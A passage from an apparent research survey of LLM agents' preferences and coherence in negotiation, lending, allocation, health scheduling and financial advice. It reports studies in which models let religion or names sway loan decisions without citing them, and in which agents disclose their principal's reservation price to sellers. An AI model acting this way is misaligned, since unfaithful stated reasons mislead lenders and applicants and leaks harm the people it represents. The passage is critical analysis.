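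Smaller models are harder to steer precisely. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, found that prompts moved models of seven or eight billion parameters in the right direction but not to a chosen level of risk tolerance, and that examples of choices had unstable effects. *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (2025) reports that prompting a model to be risk averse also activated unrelated concepts inside it, and that stronger prompts didn't change its choices smoothly. A client who asks for slightly more caution may therefore get much more. Adjusting the model's internal features directly gave finer control than prompting.

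### When everyone has the same goal

The people in Ellis and Huang's experiment differed in what they wanted as well as in how well they described it. *Agentic Interactions* (Imas, Lee and Misra, 2025) removed the first difference by giving everyone the same goal. Participants wrote instructions for agents that negotiated over a used Toyota with other participants' agents. Without a deal, the seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could buy from a dealer for $22,000. A deal therefore left $4,000 to divide, and participants earned more if their agents won more of it. They could rehearse the negotiation as often as they liked before submitting their instructions.

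*Agentic Interactions* reports that outcomes varied at least as much when agents negotiated for people as when people negotiated with each other directly. Differences in the text of the instructions explained 63% of the variation. Measured traits of the people who wrote the instructions, such as personality and demographics, explained about 17%, although the agents had no information about these traits. Changing the model made little difference. Imas and colleagues call the skill of writing effective instructions "machine fluency" and warn that it could become a new source of inequality.

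In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents traded the belongings of 69 Anthropic employees without asking them to approve any deal. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices after Anthropic adjusted for what the sellers had asked for. The choice of model mattered more. Claude Opus 4.5 sold the same item for an average of $2.68 more than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 did, and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12.

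The two results may differ because Imas and colleagues had participants write their agents' instructions, whereas Anthropic based its prompts on interviews that Claude conducted. The interviews probably evened out differences in writing skill, but they lasted less than ten minutes and could miss things. One agent bought its principal exactly the same snowboard he already owned. The choice matched his taste, but the agent apparently lacked the information that he had no use for a second one.

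### Training a preference into the model

Instructions and examples work only while they are in the prompt. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so the preference stays when the prompt changes. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B toward two target values of β, the measure of risk aversion they estimate from forced choices. The targets were 0.0001, which is close to risk neutral, and 0.0045, which is more cautious.

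For each pair of portfolios in the training data, Buchanan and Foster used their utility formula to calculate the logit gap implied by the target β and a chosen κ, the scale that converts utility into logits. They then trained the model to bring its actual gap closer to the calculated gap. They also penalised the model for favouring a label, for having cyclic preferences, and for changing the odds between two portfolios when a worse third one appeared.

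The earlier choice was between a portfolio with a 6% return and a riskier one with an 8% return. Based on the estimates, the untuned model would pick the 6% portfolio 53% of the time, the model with the cautious target 57% of the time, and the nearly risk-neutral one 12% of the time.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Estimated β | κ | Identical options | Transitivity | Irrelevant options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
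| Untuned | 0.0091 | 0.039 | 0.836 | 0.994 | 0.920 |
| Target 0.0001 | 0.000087 | 1.001 | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.948 |
| Target 0.0045 | 0.004560 | 0.719 | 0.987 | 0.958 | 0.800 |

Buchanan and Foster write that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals of the estimates, but neither does. The standard errors are 0.000003 and 0.000017, which give intervals of about 0.000081 to 0.000093 and 0.004527 to 0.004593. The errors would hardly matter to a client, because in the choice between the 6% and 8% portfolios, neither changes the difference in value by more than 0.04 points of return.

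The coherence scores are more concerning, because the model with the cautious target did worse than the untuned model on both transitivity and irrelevant options. The drop on irrelevant options is misleading, because the untuned model's very low κ inflates its score. The third portfolio shifted the untuned model's preferences by about 4 points of return and the tuned model's by about 0.6.

That explanation doesn't work for transitivity, which depends only on which portfolio has the higher score. Five of the 120 chains that Buchanan and Foster tested formed cycles, even though the training penalised cycles. Five cycles are too few to estimate the rate precisely, but they show that a developer can hit a target for risk aversion and still introduce contradictions.

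A developer might want a high κ so that the agent acts on its preference more reliably. When Buchanan and Foster raised the target κ from 1 to 4 in the nearly risk-neutral model, its score on irrelevant options fell from 0.948 to 0.496. Most of this drop comes from the larger logits, but the shift in points of return also nearly tripled, from about 0.1 to 0.28.

Fine-tuning also requires someone to know the client's β. Ellis and Huang fitted a standard economic model of risk aversion to each person's 13 choices, and it predicted 75% of that person's new choices, about as many as Claude did. A short questionnaire can therefore provide a useful estimate, but it is much less precise than the training. Buchanan and Foster tested their models on new portfolios in the same format as the training data, so their results don't show whether the trained preference would carry over to choosing a mortgage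 or an insurance policy.

Training a separate model for every client would be cumbersome, even though each of these took less than three hours to train. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a single model that takes the desired level of risk as a setting. Feeding the setting directly into the model's parameters controlled its behaviour more reliably than stating it in the prompt.

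### Training for coherence itself

Andrews proposes penalising incoherence during training. A developer would generate choice problems, collect the model's answers and calculate how badly the answers contradict one another. Nobody has to label any answer as correct, so the developer can create as many problems as training needs. For probabilities, the penalty is the largest profit a Dutch book could guarantee, and for spending choices it is 1 − CCEI.

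For choices with uncertain payoffs, Andrews turns Echenique and Saito's condition into a score called E. The condition compares pairs of payoffs, one larger than the other. The tester multiplies each larger payoff by a number e between 0 and 1 and drops any pair in which that payoff is no longer larger. E is the highest e at which the remaining pairs satisfy the condition, and the penalty is 1 − E. In the earlier ticket example, the contradiction required two pairs: 10 and 3 rain tickets, and 2 and 1 dry tickets. Halving the larger payoffs removes the second pair, so E and the penalty are both 0.5.

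These penalties don't determine what the model should believe or want. If a model gives a 60% chance of rain and a 50% chance of no rain, a bettor could guarantee a profit of 5% of the stake. Training could remove the penalty by changing the forecasts to 60% and 40%, or to 1% and 99%. Andrews therefore presents the penalties as an addition to other training methods.

Andrews also recommends giving the model a fixed role in each batch of questions and checking for contradictions only within that role. An agent for a firm with many clients should invest cautiously for a retired client and more boldly for a young one, but a penalty calculated across both would count the difference as a contradiction.

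Coherence training could make an agent less faithful to the person it acts for. Three-quarters of the people in Ellis and Huang's experiment showed at least one pattern that expected utility rules out, so an agent that always maximised expected utility couldn't reproduce all of their choices. Whether it should try to reproduce them depends on whether those people would defend the choices or regard them as mistakes. A developer could also use a weaker set of axioms that allows some of these patterns. But coherence training can sometimes help a model predict people who aren't fully coherent. Andrews reports that Aguiar and Kashaev improved a model's predictions of people's purchases by fine-tuning it on artificial data that satisfied GARP.

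Buchanan and Foster's extra penalties offer a small test of the general idea, although they were tied to a target utility function. Without most of these penalties, the model with the cautious target scored 0.587 on irrelevant options and 0.999 on transitivity. With them, it scored 0.800 and 0.958, so penalising several kinds of incoherence at once improved its handling of irrelevant options but made its choices slightly less transitive.

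### What a seller can learn from the agent

An agent that knows its client's preferences can reveal them to a seller. Alavi and Nozari (2026), in *When Agents Shop for You*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 shop for headphones on behalf of six imaginary consumers, from a graduate student on a tight budget to a serious audiophile. They gave each consumer a maximum price between $50 and $500 but didn't tell the agent what it was. Another copy of the model then read the agent's conversation with the seller and estimated the maximum price.

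The estimates rose by an average of $1.00 for every extra dollar in the assigned price. When the agent had a budget in dollars and an instruction to keep it secret, the estimates rose by only 21 cents. Removing all mentions of the consumer's job, lifestyle and possessions from the conversations still left a rise of 93 cents per dollar, because the agent's shopping behaviour also revealed what the consumer was like. The student's agent debated whether a better pair was worth another $40, while the audiophile's agent asked technical questions and didn't object to a price of $400.

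The experiment didn't measure what real shoppers would pay. When Alavi and Nozari wrote three different descriptions of a consumer with a $300 limit, the average estimates were $290, $386 and $480. The close match overall therefore shows mainly that Claude interpreted the descriptions much as the researchers did. The same model also played the buyer, the seller and the estimator, which may have made the buyer's limit easier to estimate. Even so, only 58% of individual estimates were within a quarter of the assigned price. For the consumer with a $200 limit, the average estimate was $260, and a seller who charged that much would have lost the sale.

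Alavi and Nozari conclude that privacy instructions in the prompt can't prevent this leakage. Their evidence doesn't establish this, because they edited the conversations afterwards and never told an agent with a consumer description to hide its client's preferences. A client can reveal less by giving the agent only a secret budget, but the agent then has less to guide its choice. Moving the preferences from the prompt into the model's weights probably wouldn't prevent the leakage, since a seller could still infer them from the agent's behaviour.

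Alavi and Nozari suggest placing an intermediary between client and agent to turn the description into a generic request, varying the description between sessions, or pooling many buyers so that a seller can't link a conversation to a person. All three would make the agent's service less personal or less consistent.

Agents can also give away a client's position more directly. In an example from *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026), an agent selling a used car tells the buyer that the owner seems motivated. Another agent keeps the owner's minimum price out of the conversation but includes it in the advertisement it drafts.

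How much such a disclosure costs depends on what the other side can do with it. The seller in the headphone experiment had fixed list prices and could offer a discount of at most 10%, so it couldn't raise the price for the audiophile. If it could set a personal price, and no rival sold the same headphones for less, a client willing to pay $500 for a $250 pair could lose up to $250. In *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), the other side responds by fixed rules to what the agent reveals, so a tester can measure this cost by running the same negotiation with and without a disclosure and comparing the results.

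## Loans and the sharing out of scarce resources

A shopping agent's bad choices usually harm the client who sent it. A lender's agent also makes decisions about people who never chose to use it. A rejected applicant can't see how the agent treated anyone else, so incoherent choices can do harm even when the lender loses nothing.

An agent that ranks people incoherently may approve one applicant and refuse another with the same finances. Its ranking of two applicants may also depend on who else is in the batch. A bank with money for ten loans will rightly refuse someone when a stronger applicant arrives, but the new applicant shouldn't change how the others rank against each other. Buchanan and Foster's models showed a similar weakness when a worse third portfolio was added to the list.

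The cut-off can also change with the wording of the prompt. Suppose an agent asked whom to approve refuses applicants whose debt payments exceed 40% of their income, but when asked whom to reject, it refuses anyone above 36%. Applicants between 36% and 40% are then approved under the first wording and refused under the second. The agent may rank applicants identically both times, so a test of transitivity would miss the problem.

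### Three applicants and one loan

Suppose a lender has money for one more loan and three people apply.

| Applicant | Income | Credit score | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | $70,000 | 700 | $5,000 |
| Ben | $60,000 | 660 | $15,000 |
| Carla | $50,000 | 740 | $10,000 |

The agent compares two applicants at a time and picks the one who is better on at least two of three measures, which are income, credit score and savings. It prefers Ana to Ben for her income and credit score, Ben to Carla for his income and savings, and Carla to Ana for her credit score and savings.

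If the agent compares Ana and Ben first, Ana wins but then loses to Carla, who gets the loan. If it starts with Ben and Carla, Ana gets the loan, and if it starts with Carla and Ana, Ben does. In each case the loan goes to the applicant left out of the first comparison, so an agent that compares applications in the order they arrive would lend to the last person to apply.

A loan officer who checked any one of these comparisons would find a sensible reason for it. An agent choosing at random would produce a cycle a quarter of the time, but this rule produces one every time it is applied to these three applicants.

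Scoring each applicant separately rules out cycles, but the score can still depend on how the application is written.

### Writing style and approvals

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether details unrelated to an applicant's finances changed loan decisions. Seven models acted as loan officers on 2,500 synthetic applications. Another language model read a small sample, proposed features that might matter, and wrote two versions of each application, one with more of a given feature and one with less.

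The table shows statistically significant effects that the models rarely mentioned. An effect qualified only if the model cited the feature as a reason in at most 30% of the cases where its decision changed.

| Feature that raised approvals | Models | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Formal tone | Gemma 3 12B and 27B | 3.3 and 4.4 |
| Proficient English | Gemma 3 12B and 27B, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.5, 4.8 and 2.1 |
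| Female applicant | Five of the seven models | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Minority ethnicity | Claude Sonnet 4, QwQ-32B | 2.0 to 6.0 |
| Minority religion | Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.7 |

The researchers found this effect of tone only in the two Gemma models. For the other five, they either found no significant effect or didn't test for one.

In one pair of loan applications, a sentence about the applicant's religion changed Claude's decision, but Claude didn't mention religion either time. It treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one version and as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the other. Across all cases where religion changed its decision, Claude cited religion only 12.4% of the time.

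These increases are net figures, so they can understate how many people are affected. If a formal rewrite changes the decision from rejection to approval for 7% of applicants and from approval to rejection for 3%, the approval rate rises by only 4 percentage points, although the decision changes for 10%. The rewriting may also have changed more than the intended feature. An automated check for this removed 42% of the proposed features, but some flawed rewrites probably remained.

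QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason, left as many influences on its loan decisions unmentioned as a comparable model without that training. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned demographic details far more often than the other models, but in loan decisions it typically called them irrelevant. A lender reading an agent's reasoning can't treat such a statement as proof that the detail had no effect.

### Separating the applicant from the wording

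A lender would want its agent's decisions to vary with the applicants' finances and with little else. Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, provide a way to measure this. They divide the variance of a model's answers into three parts:

total variance = variance between requests + variance between wordings of the same request + variance between repeated answers to the same prompt

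For a lender, the "request" is the applicant's financial position. Suppose an agent approves a strong applicant 90% of the time when the application is in formal English and 70% when it is in plain English, and a weaker applicant 50% and 30% of the time. If an approval counts as 1 and a refusal as 0, the total variance is 0.24. The difference between the applicants accounts for 0.04 of it (17%), the wording for 0.01 (4%), and chance for the remaining 0.19 (79%).

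Plain English lowers each applicant's chance of approval by 20 percentage points, even though the wording share is 4%. The share is small only because the agent's decisions are so random. A lender should therefore look at the size of each effect as well as its share.

Kunievsky and Evans applied their method to five Llama and Gemma models, which answered 24 kinds of estimation question on topics such as personal finance and travel. Each question had 12 versions with different facts, and each version was worded in ten ways. Changes in the facts explained about 20% of the variance in answers for the two smallest models and about 50% for the three larger ones. Wording also affected the larger models more. The smallest models seemed less sensitive to it mainly because their answers were noisy. Lowering the temperature reduced the noise but did not remove the effect of wording.

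The paper also adapts the method to loan decisions by replacing variance with entropy, a measure of unpredictability that works for categories such as "approve" and "reject". It warns that phrasing often reflects a person's dialect or education. An agent that reacts to phrasing can therefore disadvantage a group without any information about who belongs to it.

### Telling inconsistency from discrimination

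An agent can discriminate and still be perfectly consistent. For example, it could charge everyone with a certain kind of surname an extra percentage point of interest, and its decisions could still be repeatable and its ranking transitive. An agent can also be very inconsistent without favouring any group.

Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFairBench*, show that the two are easy to confuse. They wrote 12 loan applications and submitted each under six kinds of name, associated with White, Black and Hispanic men and women. The model approved or refused each loan and assigned one of five interest-rate tiers.

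The tests found no evidence that an applicant's name affected the interest rate Claude Haiku assigned. When finances were identical, the highest and lowest tiers across the six names differed by an average of 0.67 to 0.83 tiers, depending on the prompt. However, the interest rate also varied between runs when Haiku saw the same application under the same name. The spread across names was only 71% to 82% of what this noise alone would produce in six runs.

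An earlier draft of the same paper had reported substantial disparity, because the gap between the highest and lowest results across six names was about 2.4 times the difference between two repeated runs. But six random numbers spread more widely than two. If the noise follows a bell curve, the gap would average 2.25 times the difference even if the names had no effect, so almost all of the apparent discrimination came from comparing six results with two.

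Morla and colleagues also tested whether a more elaborate set-up makes disparities larger, as their theory predicted. The model either decided immediately, reasoned step by step, acted out a debate between an advocate and a sceptic, or could say that it wanted more information. Disparities didn't grow steadily along this sequence. The spread across names jumped for Llama 3.1 8B when it could ask for information, but no group had a consistent advantage in any lending test. Each set-up was a single prompt, and the model never received the information it asked for, so the results may not apply to agents that use tools or work in teams.

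Noise can also hide real discrimination. In four of the hiring tests, the groups' average scores differed consistently, with White men's names scoring lowest. The gap between the highest and lowest groups was only 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100, too small to stand out from the differences between runs. The lending tests used half as many applications, so they could easily have missed an effect of this size.

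A lender would need a lot of data to detect a small gap in approval rates between groups. Suppose an agent approves 50% of one group and 46% of another with the same finances, and its decisions on individual files are close to coin flips. The lender would need about 2,400 applications from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level.

Averages can hide discrimination even in a large sample. If an agent favours men under one prompt and favours women by the same amount under another, the overall gap between men and women is zero, although every applicant faced a biased decision.

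A model can also pass a large test and become biased later. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026), a preliminary paper by Bank of England researchers, compared 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the name was associated with Black or White Americans. Gemma 3 12B showed no gap in approvals. But the two sets of names produced different patterns inside the model, and adding the difference between those patterns to its middle layers could reverse almost all of its decisions. The reversal worked mainly in one direction in Gemma 3 and in the opposite direction in Qwen 2.5.

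Ordinary applicants cannot alter a model's internal activations, so we can conclude little about everyday lending from this result alone. Another of their experiments is more worrying for lenders, because a second language model made Gemma significantly biased against applicants with Black-associated names just by repeatedly revising the prompt, without ever directly telling it to discriminate. A lender should therefore repeat its fairness tests whenever it changes the prompt.

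### Reasons for a refusal

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate on grounds such as race, religion and sex. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires a lender that refuses a consumer's application to give specific reasons or explain how to obtain them, generally within 30 days of receiving the completed application. The official commentary requires the reasons to describe accurately the factors the lender considered.

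An agent's written reasoning is a poor source for the reasons a lender gives a rejected applicant. In the example about religion, the letter would have given the ratio of debt to income as the reason, although Claude approved an application with the same ratio in the other version. A lender could test a stated reason by changing only that factor and running the application again several times. If the decision stays the same, or changes just as often when the file is left as it was, the stated reason doesn't explain the refusal.

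The EU's AI Act classifies systems that assess the creditworthiness of individuals as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. High-risk systems are subject to requirements on risk management, record-keeping, accuracy and human oversight. Under the 2024 text, these requirements would apply from August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

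EU data-protection law restricts decisions made solely by automated means. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that producing a credit score can be such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it. A lender therefore might not avoid these restrictions by having an employee sign off on an AI agent's scores.

### Dividing money

An agent that divides money or time among people has to weigh one person's gain against another's. *What Do LLMs Want?*, a Federal Reserve working paper by Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), studied this trade-off in ten open-weight models with a version of the dictator game. Player A offers player B a share of a pot of money. If B refuses, A keeps the whole pot, so a player A who cares only about money should offer nothing.

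Most of the models offered something close to half. To measure how strongly they avoided unequal outcomes, Cook and colleagues used a formula based on work by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. If A offers a share p, its utility is

v(p) = (1 − p) − a · max(1 − 2p, 0) − b · max(2p − 1, 0)

The first term is the money that A keeps. The number a measures A's dislike of getting more than B, and b measures its dislike of getting less. While the offer is below half, giving away one more percentage point costs A one point of money but reduces the inequality penalty by 2a points. A therefore shares equally if a is above 0.5 and keeps everything if a is below 0.5.

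The estimates of a, converted from the logarithms in the paper, ranged from about 1.5 to 3.7 for eight of the models. The exceptions were Llama 4 Maverick, with an estimate of 0.17, and Gemma 3, which always offered nothing. Cook and colleagues compare the models with a human average of about 0.42. The formula predicts no sharing at that value, but many people do share because individuals differ from the average.

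The size of the pot had almost no effect on the offers, which suggests a stable preference. The model's role had a much larger effect. The table shows the estimated offers when the model advised player A, when it played player A, and when it divided the pot with the user.

| Model | Advising A | Playing A | Dividing with the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 1% | 45% | 46% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6% | 51% | 29% |
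| Llama 4 Maverick | 2% | 2% | 20% |
| Phi 4 | 52% | 45% | 54% |

Llama 4 Scout might give away almost half the money if a firm let it make offers itself, even if the firm had tested it as an adviser and concluded that it always protects its client's money.

Offers also fell when Cook and colleagues presented the game as a currency trade, in which a trader could offer a buyer a discount but would get the full market price if the buyer refused. Both Llama 4 models then offered no discount. The payoffs have the same structure as in the original game, but offering less in the trade isn't necessarily incoherent. Someone can reasonably share a windfall with a stranger and still refuse to give a financial institution a discount for nothing.

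Generous offers may also reflect a tendency to be agreeable. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen 2.5 gave away more than people did in the dictator game. But in the ultimatum game, where a refusal leaves both players with nothing, every model except DeepSeek-V3 would accept less than people would. GPT-4o accepted $1 in all 100 runs. An agent that strongly disliked inequality would probably reject very unequal offers. An agent that gives generously and accepts almost anything would negotiate poorly for its principal.

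Models can also be less generous in games than their answers to direct questions suggest. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated models' preferences from such answers and used the estimates to predict the results of several games. The models consistently won more for themselves than predicted.

### Accepting a job

Cook and colleagues also had models search for a job. Each day the model received unemployment benefit and a wage offer. It could accept the offer permanently or turn it down and wait for a better one. A coherent searcher has a minimum acceptable wage. It takes every offer above that wage, refuses every offer below it, and never accepts less than the benefit.

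Nearly all the models sometimes accepted a wage below the benefit. The larger ones usually had a recognisable minimum, but the smallest, Mistral 7B, accepted almost every offer. Two versions of Phi 4 trained to reason were less consistent than the ordinary version.

Where a minimum existed, Cook and colleagues used it to calculate a daily discount factor, the value today of a dollar received tomorrow. The averages mostly fell between 0.2 and 0.8, so $100 tomorrow was worth $20 to $80 today. Few people are that impatient. The estimates also depended on how the task was described. Presenting it as a job search instead of the sale of a financial asset raised Mistral Small 3.1's discount factor by 0.46 and lowered Phi 4's by 0.38.

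These numbers probably measure mistakes as well as impatience. In the job-search prompt, the model's goal was to maximise its lifetime income, and its only reason to discount the future was a stated daily chance of dying. The question therefore had a right answer, and a model that accepted a low wage may have misjudged its chances of a better one.

### Setting priorities in health care

Hospitals have to weigh patients' waiting times against costs and staff workload. In *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems*, Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could supply the weights for such decisions. Their agents chose between ways of running a service and didn't rank individual patients.

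In an experiment on scheduling appointments, three agents built on Qwen 3.5 4B represented a clinic's intake staff, its doctor and its scheduler. Each rated the importance of patients' waiting time, the doctor's idle time and overtime from 1 to 9. At first, each agent gave the goal associated with its role more weight than the other agents did, in all 12 combinations of agent and clinic conditions.

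The agents then saw one another's ratings and revised their own over three rounds. Afterwards, only three of the 12 differences clearly remained, and six had reversed. When the agents also exchanged arguments, one remained and three reversed. A formula that moved each rating towards the group average preserved all 12 differences because it never changes the order of the ratings. A hospital that wants to hear from each role should therefore collect the ratings before any discussion.

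The second experiment concerned the opening hours of a minor injuries unit in an emergency department. Longer hours shorten waits but use more staff time. Qwen 3.5 9B and 27B each took the roles of patient, physician and operations manager, and chose one opening schedule from each pair. Every pair appeared in both orders.

The agents picked the same schedule in both orders for only 19% to 61% of the pairs. The 9B model chose the first option 85% to 90% of the time, and the 27B model 69% to 82%. Noise explains part of the disagreement, because the agents changed their answers in 10% to 25% of cases even when the order stayed the same. Boresta and colleagues had turned off the models' reasoning mode, and leaving it on might have reduced the effect of order.

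When one schedule had both shorter waits and fewer opening hours, the 27B model always chose it. Its choices depended on order only when it had to trade one goal against the other, which is the judgement the hospital wanted from it. A test without such trade-offs would have missed most of the problem.

The operations manager played by the 27B model was the most consistent of the six agents. Its estimated weight on waiting time was 0.64, with a 95% interval from 0.58 to 0.80. That interval means it would open the unit for between 6 and 17 extra hours a week to cut the average wait by one minute, a range too wide to be much use for planning a hospital's staffing.

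Boresta and colleagues therefore also tried a more cautious rule, which picks the schedule with the best worst-case score across all the plausible weights. In five of the six cases, it picked a different schedule from the one that scored best under the average weight.

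## Financial advice and trading for clients

Millions of people ask chatbots about their own money, and many don't say how much risk they want to take. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) had American adults write requests for investment advice. Only 40% mentioned their attitude to risk, so the model had to assume one for everyone else.

### A lifetime of GPT-5.2's advice

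The 1,000 participants each wrote one prompt describing their finances, one asking how much to spend over the coming year, and one asking how to divide their savings between stocks and safer options. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 answered, and a smaller model converted its advice into dollar amounts.

Choukhmane and colleagues then simulated 1,000 people who followed such advice every year from age 22 until they died, at 90 at the latest. Each year, the program picked a prompt written by a participant of similar age, income and employment status and replaced its figures with the simulated person's. Random changes in wages, jobs and market returns then determined that person's finances a year later. GPT-5.2 had no memory of its earlier advice.

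The advice would improve most people's finances. A third of the participants owned no stocks, and in every age group, more than a fifth had less than $10,000 in savings. In the simulation, nearly everyone owned stocks, and almost everyone had more than $10,000 by age 30. They kept an average of about 65% of their savings in stocks, mostly in diversified funds, compared with about 30% for the participants. The share in stocks fell after age 45, as standard theory recommends.

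These gains depend on people following the advice year after year. Applying it once to the participants' actual finances raised stock ownership by only 5 to 10 percentage points.

Chatbots don't always recommend diversified funds. ThinkAdvisor's *Chatbots chase headlines when picking stocks, research finds* (2026) describes a study in which ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok managed a hypothetical household's investments. All four recommended few assets and favoured large technology companies that were in the news. A request to manage investments invites stock picks more than a question about stocks and safer options does, which may explain the difference.

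### Patience, round numbers and drifting portfolios

Choukhmane and colleagues also compared the advice with the choices of a simulated investor who maximises expected lifetime utility. They estimated which discount factor and degree of risk aversion would bring this investor's choices closest to the advice. The discount factor is yearly and applies to well-being instead of money.

| Model and prompts | Discount factor | Risk aversion |
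|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, participants' prompts | 1.034 | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.2, researchers' prompt | 0.990 | 4.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, participants' prompts | 1.054 | 5.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, participants' prompts | 1.032 | 5.3 |

A risk aversion of 5.3 is within the usual range for people. Someone with this value would give up about 2.6% of their spending to avoid a coin toss that would raise or lower it by 10%. The discount factor of 1.034 is strange because it makes well-being in 20 years count almost twice as much as well-being today. GPT-5.2 may recommend saving so much because people tend to save less than their advisers suggest, but a client who followed the advice exactly would save too much.

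Cook and colleagues' job-search experiment, which used different models, had implied extreme impatience. Such estimates may therefore measure the rule a model applies to a particular task more than its general attitude to the future.

The advice often followed simple rules. In the simulation, 31% of recommended saving rates were multiples of 10%. In retirement, over 98% of recommended withdrawals were at or below 4% of savings, a popular rule of thumb, while the simulated investor almost always withdrew more.

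When simulated clients lost their jobs and about half their income, GPT-5.2 had them cut their spending by about as much, even if they had plenty of savings. The simulated investor instead used savings to keep spending almost unchanged.

GPT-5.2 also let portfolios drift. Suppose a client has $60,000 in stocks and $40,000 in bonds, and the bonds hold their value. If stocks rise by 25%, they make up 65% of the portfolio, and if they fall by 25%, they make up 53%. The simulated investor would trade to restore the original balance. GPT-5.2 usually advised clients on where to put new savings and left their existing holdings alone, so the balance changed almost exactly as much as it would have from market returns alone. Households in an earlier study had offset about half of this drift.

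In their own prompt, the researchers gave GPT-5.2 complete financial details and told it to act as a professional trained in lifetime financial planning. This made it rely less on round numbers and make smaller spending cuts after job loss, but portfolios drifted as before.

### Different advice for men and women

Choukhmane and colleagues compared groups of clients by repeating the simulation with prompts from one group at a time. The simulated clients had the same luck with jobs and markets in every run, so any difference between groups came from the prompts and GPT-5.2's responses to them.

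| Whose prompts | Average wealth at 60 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Women, compared with men | $60,000 (4.1%) lower | 2.94 points less in stocks |
| People who made a mistake on a financial literacy test, compared with those who made none | $46,000 (4.1%) lower | 1.64 points less in stocks |
| People who hadn't used AI for financial advice, compared with those who had | $100,000 (5.7%) lower | Less saving |

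A further experiment examined why women's prompts led to less investment in stocks. The researchers randomly added either "I am a man" or "I am a woman" to the 83% of prompts that didn't reveal the writer's gender. The recommended proportion in diversified stock funds was 1.50 percentage points lower in a single year for women's prompts with a female label than for men's prompts with a male label. About two-thirds of this gap (0.96 points) came from differences in what women and men had written. For example, men mentioned stocks more often, while women more often mentioned debt and safe deposits. The other third (0.54 points) came from GPT-5.2's response to the label.

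These fractions apply to one year's advice, not to the $60,000 gap in wealth. The experiment measured only the effect of stating one's gender outright, but a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations could infer it without being told. Labels for race had no clear effect on the advice.

### Incoherent, or just not the client's choice?

GPT-5.2's estimated discount factor implies that it values the future more than the present. An agent can be this patient and still have coherent preferences, but few clients would choose that trade-off if they understood it. The rounding also does little to undermine coherence, because an adviser who considers only multiples of 10% can still rank them consistently.

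The spending cuts after job loss are harder to classify. Someone who saves for bad times and then doesn't touch the savings seems to contradict themselves, and the simulated investor's utility function can't explain it. A function in which wealth has value for its own sake might explain it, along with the high saving and the small withdrawals in retirement. The advice would then be coherent, but it would suit a client who enjoys being rich more than spending money.

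The drifting portfolios are better evidence of incoherence. Suppose two clients are the same age and have the same income and $100,000 each in savings, but past returns have left one with 65% in stocks and the other with 53%. If trading is free, both can choose from the same portfolios, and an adviser with a stable ranking of those portfolios would pick the same one for both. GPT-5.2 tends to leave each client's portfolio as it is. Taxes and fees can justify this in real life, but they would have to be large to justify almost never rebalancing.

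When the researchers ran the same prompt five times, the recommended share in stocks had a median standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points. If the variation follows a bell curve, a client who asked twice would typically get answers about 7 points apart, or $7,000 on savings of $100,000. This difference is much larger than the effect of a gender label, but random differences largely cancel out over a lifetime of advice instead of accumulating as a bias in one direction does.

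As with loans, treating men and women differently can be coherent. GPT-5.2 may be using gender as a clue to how much risk a client wants. Its advice would still not match the preferences of a woman who wants as much risk as a man who wrote the same prompt. Varying advice according to what people write is easier to defend if their words reflect what they want. But someone who doesn't mention stocks may know little about them, and advice that follows such a prompt closely would preserve the gap in knowledge.

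*When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong* (2026) reports a clearer failure. Models chose between a safe and a risky asset after seeing images unrelated to the payoffs. Positive images made them choose the risky asset 16.8 percentage points more often but hardly changed their stated probability that it was good. A stable attitude to risk can't explain the shift, since neither the payoffs nor the stated beliefs had changed much.

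### Whose preferences does a model start with?

*AI and Perception Biases in Investments* (Fedyk, Kakhbod and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4 with 1,272 Americans. Both rated stocks, bonds and cash, then compared them in pairs and could answer "indifferent". GPT-4's comparisons were transitive in 98.7% of its runs, compared with 84.4% for people.

The gap in transitivity between GPT-4 and people is smaller than it looks because GPT-4 never answered "indifferent". Among people who never gave that answer, 95.7% were transitive, compared with 72.0% of those who gave it at least once. Indifference makes the test harder because someone who is indifferent between stocks and bonds, and between bonds and cash, must also be indifferent between stocks and cash. Random answers pass 75% of the time if none of them is "indifferent", but only 37% of the time if at least one is. Fedyk and colleagues found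 that people often answered "indifferent" when they knew little about the investments, so some of the violations may reflect incomplete rankings rather than cyclical ones.

Three broad types of asset are also easy to rank. The result doesn't show that GPT-4 could consistently rank 20 similar funds.

In another part of the study, GPT-4 rated the assets without being told whom it represented. In 83% of runs, its ratings most closely matched those of young people with high incomes, although this group made up less than 30% of the people surveyed. When the prompt specified an age, gender and income, the correlation between GPT-4's average ratings and people's was 0.73.

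Fedyk and colleagues then tested whether GPT-4 preferred stocks or was imitating a typical investor. They added up to 20 invented survey answers in which young, rich people disliked stocks and older, poorer people liked them. With 20 such answers, over half of GPT-4's ratings matched those of older people with low incomes, who in reality rated stocks lower. This suggests that the model's default came from an imagined client, so real clients may be able to change it by describing themselves.

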